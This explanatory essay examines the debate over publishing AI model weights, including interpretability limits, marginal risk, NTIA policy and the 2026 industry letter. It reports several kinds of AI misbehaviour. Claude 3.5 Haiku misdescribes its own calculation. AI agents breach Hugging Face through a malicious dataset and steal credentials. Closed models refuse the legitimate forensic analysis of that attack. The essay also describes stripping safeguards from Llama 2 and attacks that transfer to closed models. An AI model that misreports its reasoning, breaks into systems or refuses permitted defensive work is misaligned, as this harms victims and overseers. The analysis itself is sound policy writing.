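The signers made their mistake in November 2023, so the May 2024 announcement cannot have caused it. The publicity for *Towards Monosemanticity* is a more likely cause. Anthropic had said then that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering rather than science, and an investor reading quickly could have concluded that the hard part was over. But Anthropic had still described an obstacle, and a16z could have asked any researcher in the field before writing to the president.

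### Interpretability in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since done much of the scaling up that was missing in 2023. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but suspects that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the team had found at most about 3% of them. OpenAI extracted 16 million features from GPT-4 in June 2024. When its researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with a reconstruction from those features, the model performed like one trained with roughly a tenth of the computation, so the features evidently missed much of what GPT-4 was doing.

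Anthropic then studied circuits, which are chains of features that show steps in a calculation. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced many such chains in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that their method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that the model described its own calculation incorrectly. It added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one. Asking a model to explain itself therefore does not solve the black-box problem.

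Other results were discouraging. Nanda's team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests, and the team made work on them a lower priority. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), published just over a year after the letter, lists many unsolved problems, from flaws in the basic methods to the difficulty of putting results to practical use. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities were among its co-authors, so it was close to a collective statement by the field.

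Amodei is more optimistic than most but still calls today's systems opaque. He would bet that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, and has set a goal for Anthropic to detect most problems by 2027. In the meantime, developers rely heavily on reading the reasoning that many newer models write out before answering. Nanda, in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, called this convenient but "very fragile", and warned against anything that would make the reasoning impossible to monitor.

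### What the letter loses without the claim

The opacity of AI models mainly weakens the argument that open models are safe because the public can inspect them. Casado's case against heavy regulation relied on this scrutiny, and it is much harder to defend if the people inspecting a model cannot understand it. Opacity is as much a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic as for Meta, because the developers of closed models cannot read the weights either.

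The claim also weakened another of the letter's complaints, that a requirement to show that models are safe would leave the field to a few big companies. If researchers had solved the black-box problem, a small company could have shown that its model was safe fairly cheaply by examining it.

The objections to the order's broad definition and the cost of reporting do not depend on interpretability, and neither do the arguments about competition with China. The argument about research arguably gets stronger if models are still black boxes, because people outside the big companies need the weights to help solve the problem. In late 2024 Yudkowsky saw a demonstration by Transluce, an independent laboratory, using an open-weight Llama model that kept answering that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that parts of the network associated with dates and Bible verses were active, and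 when they suppressed these, the model answered correctly. They could not have done this through an ordinary paid service, which returns only the model's text.

The companies behind the July 2026 letter on open weights made the more modest argument. In the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, they wrote that open weights let a broad community "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards". Outsiders can do all of this with a model that nobody fully understands.

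## Does publishing model weights make AI safer?

Publishing weights gives defenders, researchers and attackers a model that nobody can take away from them. Whether the benefit to defenders and researchers outweighs the benefit to attackers depends on what the model can do. Casado made a much stronger claim when he posted the letter on X, writing that open source is "the only way to keep software safe and free from monopoly". Even for ordinary software, "only" goes too far, since banks and airlines rely on a good deal of closed code, but decades of experience support the general idea.

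### The case from software

Programmers sum up the security argument as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), which states a16z's current case, credits the line to Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, but the programmer Eric Raymond wrote it and named it after Torvalds. The paper also cites a survey in which 78% of business users said that open source improves security, though the survey measured only their opinion.

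Once a program's maintainers fix a flaw, automatic updates deliver the fix to most users. An attacker who found the same flaw can no longer use it against anyone who has updated.

Openness can also prevent a single point of failure. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues give the example of Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in widely used processors that exposed a large share of the world's computers at once. A flaw in a closed model could similarly affect every product built on it. Companies can customise open models more freely, so their products may fail in more varied ways, but products built from the same weights can still share flaws.

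### Where the comparison breaks down

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the fullest version of the critics' case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published shortly before the letter. They accepted that open source had so far done much more good than harm, in AI as well as in software, but worried about future models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

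They drew on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on when publishing knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, whether a good defence exists and how easily that defence spreads. These factors favour publication for ordinary software, because attackers can often find flaws without help and a patch usually removes a flaw completely. But repairs to AI models tend to be partial, because researchers often cannot locate the cause of bad behaviour in the weights, and some causes lie in the training data.

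Releasing a repaired model does not change the copies people already have. Seger and colleagues admit that people neglect software updates too, but they argue that the incentives differ. A software patch protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes an ability, which gives anyone who wants that ability a good reason to keep the old version.

People with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Researchers did this to one version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without making it less capable, according to NTIA's *Public Safety*. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but only about $4 an hour to run. Once a model's weights are public, the cost of training it therefore stops few people from using it.

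People also get around the safeguards on closed models, but the developers of those models can watch for misuse, block accounts and improve the filters. In 2023 researchers used open-weight models to develop an attack on safeguards that also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Both sides can cite this result, because open weights helped to expose weaknesses in closed models but also made those weaknesses easier to find.

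Casado's comparison works best for flaws that hurt a model's own users, who want them fixed. It works badly when someone uses a model to hurt others, and hacking tools are a closer parallel for that case. Metasploit, a free program for testing whether an attacker could break into a computer system, is also useful to criminals, and security professionals have accepted that for years because criminals had other tools anyway. The same reasoning might justify publishing a model's weights, but only if the model adds little to what attackers already have.

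### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 that included Narayanan and Bommasani, built their paper around that condition. They defined marginal risk as the risk that open models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. A model that describes a dangerous pathogen adds little if Wikipedia has the same description. They proposed that anyone claiming a danger should:

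- identify the threat and who would carry it out;
- establish how large the risk is without open models;
- describe the defences that already exist;
- give evidence of what open models add;
- consider how easily new defences could cope;
- state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied this test to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk to society, though this did not mean they were wrong.

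"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. It rated the risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. It rated the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users had adapted open image models to depict particular individuals, the models could run on a laptop or a phone, and people had already been harmed. Opponents of open weights seldom lead with this example, but in early 2024 it was much better documented than any danger in section 3(k) of the order.

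Kapoor and colleagues' favourable conclusion about cybersecurity depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

Marginal risk also has a weakness as a guide to policy because its baseline moves. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release can pass the test while the total risk keeps growing. Comparing every model with the tools available in a fixed year would avoid this, but it would count dangers that are already public against a new model.

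### What the order's own consultation found

NTIA received 332 comments in its consultation on open weights and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The report used a marginal-risk approach and concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time but did not rule them out for the future.

It gave several reasons for waiting. It judged that no model then available, open or closed, helped people make biological or similar weapons more than the internet did, and that the added risk from cyberattacks was unclear. It also said that restrictions would make it harder for researchers to gather the missing evidence, and would work poorly unless other countries agreed to them.

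NTIA wanted the government to monitor the risks in the meantime. Under its *Recommendations*, officials would choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign and prepare responses in advance. They would consider acting once the added risks "substantially outweigh" the added benefits. Possible responses ranged from better spam filters and controls on physical materials to licensing or a ban on publishing certain weights. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity for much of this.

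The plan relied on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model catching up. Officials could use that time to study the closed model and decide what to do before anyone published equivalent weights, after which restrictions would achieve much less.

Ramaswamy and Perault treat the NTIA report as a turning point in favour of open source. That is fair for the immediate recommendation, which they acknowledge was short-term. They say much less about the monitoring, or about the ban that NTIA kept as an option.

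### How long is the runway?

By July 2026, open-weight models looked close behind the best American ones. That month the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled them, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote soon afterwards that distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. His estimate is rough, comes from a competitor, and covers all Chinese models, including any that stay closed.

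A gap of a few months would be shorter than the 270 days Commerce had for the NTIA report alone. Companies test their strongest models before selling them, so officials may have a little more time, but only if companies let the government see those models early.

The evidence on biology has also changed since NTIA reported. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In one trial, people using the model scored about two and a half times as high on a plan for acquiring such a weapon as people with only the internet. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company had proof that its model was dangerous in practice, and someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to do the laboratory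 work.

Open-weight models have long since passed Claude Opus 4 in general ability. They may not match it in biology, since a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. But if Anthropic published Claude Opus 4's weights, people could run the model without the filters Anthropic put around it.

OpenAI tried to measure this problem before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. That copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its high-risk level, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. This was a serious attempt at the test that Kapoor and colleagues had asked for. Part of the reassurance came from the comparison with models that other developers had already published,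 so the baseline moves as developers publish more of them.

Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing a leap in hacking ability, and let selected organisations use it to secure their software. The 2024 assessment that the risk was low assumed that defenders would have the better tools. Restricted access gave some defenders a head start, which immediate publication of the weights would not have done. Seger and colleagues had recommended this kind of staged release, though it leaves out defenders the developer does not select.

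### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence for a16z's side came in July 2026, from an attack on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. AI agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, and its staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

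Hugging Face first gave the log to leading closed models to analyze. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating a crime from a criminal. Fortune (2026) quoted Hugging Face as saying that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

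The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that the company had not yet released. Keeping the weights closed had not prevented the attack or the risk that the defenders would be locked out of their tools. The incident clearly illustrated Casado's 2023 argument that relying on closed systems leaves customers exposed.

This is only one case, however. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, advised others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed developers could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, although a small company might not think to apply until it was under attack. GLM-5.2 was useful because no supplier could refuse the work, but a criminal who downloaded the model would have the same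 advantage.

### Free from monopoly?

Casado's claim about monopoly has held up better than the one about safety. A company that can download a capable model has an alternative if its supplier raises prices. Ramaswamy and Perault cite research estimating that a switch from closed to open models would have cut average prices by more than 70% in 2025 and saved customers $25 billion.

Kapoor and colleagues expected open weights to increase competition mostly among companies that build products on top of models. Training a large model is still expensive, and open weights do little about the concentrated market for AI chips. The researchers also thought developers of open models would find it harder to improve their models because they do not see how customers use them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another using closed models, so openness is not the "only" protection against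 monopoly.

The supply of open weights has also become fairly concentrated in China, which is not what a16z wanted. Ramaswamy and Perault say that 80% of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones. They partly blame American officials' early scepticism, which they think discouraged companies from publishing weights. That explanation is hard to test because training costs and the profits from closed models could also have discouraged them.

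### The letter of July 2026

After the release of Kimi K3, the Trump administration considered banning Chinese open-weight models. The industry responded with Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Its 25 original signers included a16z, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Replit. OpenAI, Google and Amazon joined later, and by 3 August Microsoft's website listed more than 270 companies and organisations as signers.

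The signatories of the 2023 letter were individuals, many of them investors and founders who feared that regulation would benefit big technology companies. Many of those companies signed the new letter alongside a16z. The new letter still warns against leaving AI to a few closed providers, but it no longer includes the complaint that safety rules favour large firms or the objections to the definition and reporting duties in Biden's order.

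Besides the right to publish, the signers wanted the government to give startups and researchers access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation, which American companies accuse Chinese developers of using to copy their models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes this defense as the one surprising part of the letter. The signers accepted that unlawful copying was a problem but wanted narrow legal remedies for it.

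The signers repeat the 2023 arguments about competition, American leadership and the record of open-source software, but they argue more carefully about safety. They concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They do not repeat the claim that researchers have solved the black-box problem. Where Casado had called open source the only way to keep software safe, they write that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to AI safety. Their main security argument is that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and the Hugging Face break-in was a recent example.

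The signers never mention China by name, although the threatened ban was aimed at Chinese models. In 2023 they could present open source as a way to stay ahead of China. By 2026 many American companies depended on Chinese weights, so a ban would have hurt them. Forlini noted that the signers also had commercial reasons. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Replit builds its products on models that other companies train.

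### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). It sells access to closed models, but so do OpenAI and Google. Dario Amodei published Anthropic's reply three days after the letter, writing that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses.

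Amodei disagreed with the signers about safety. He thought it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and that broad access helps attackers more than defenders. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, as the American programme to develop Covid vaccines had shown. People's immune systems cannot be updated like software, whereas Hugging Face could repair its systems within days.

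He proposed three measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The testing would go well beyond the reports that Biden's order had required. It would not apply to weaker models, including those from startups and universities, so much of the 2023 letter's complaint about small companies would not apply to it.

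Testing every model the same way would still affect open and closed developers differently. If a closed model gives dangerous help with biology, its developer can add filters, monitor its customers and test again. A developer that wants to publish the weights has to remove the ability from the model so that later training cannot easily restore it. Amodei mentions early research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make this possible. Until such methods work reliably, a strict test would keep some models closed even if no law banned open weights. The test would also have to apply in China, where companies develop the strongest open-weight models. Amodei thinks China's government might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because they threaten China too.
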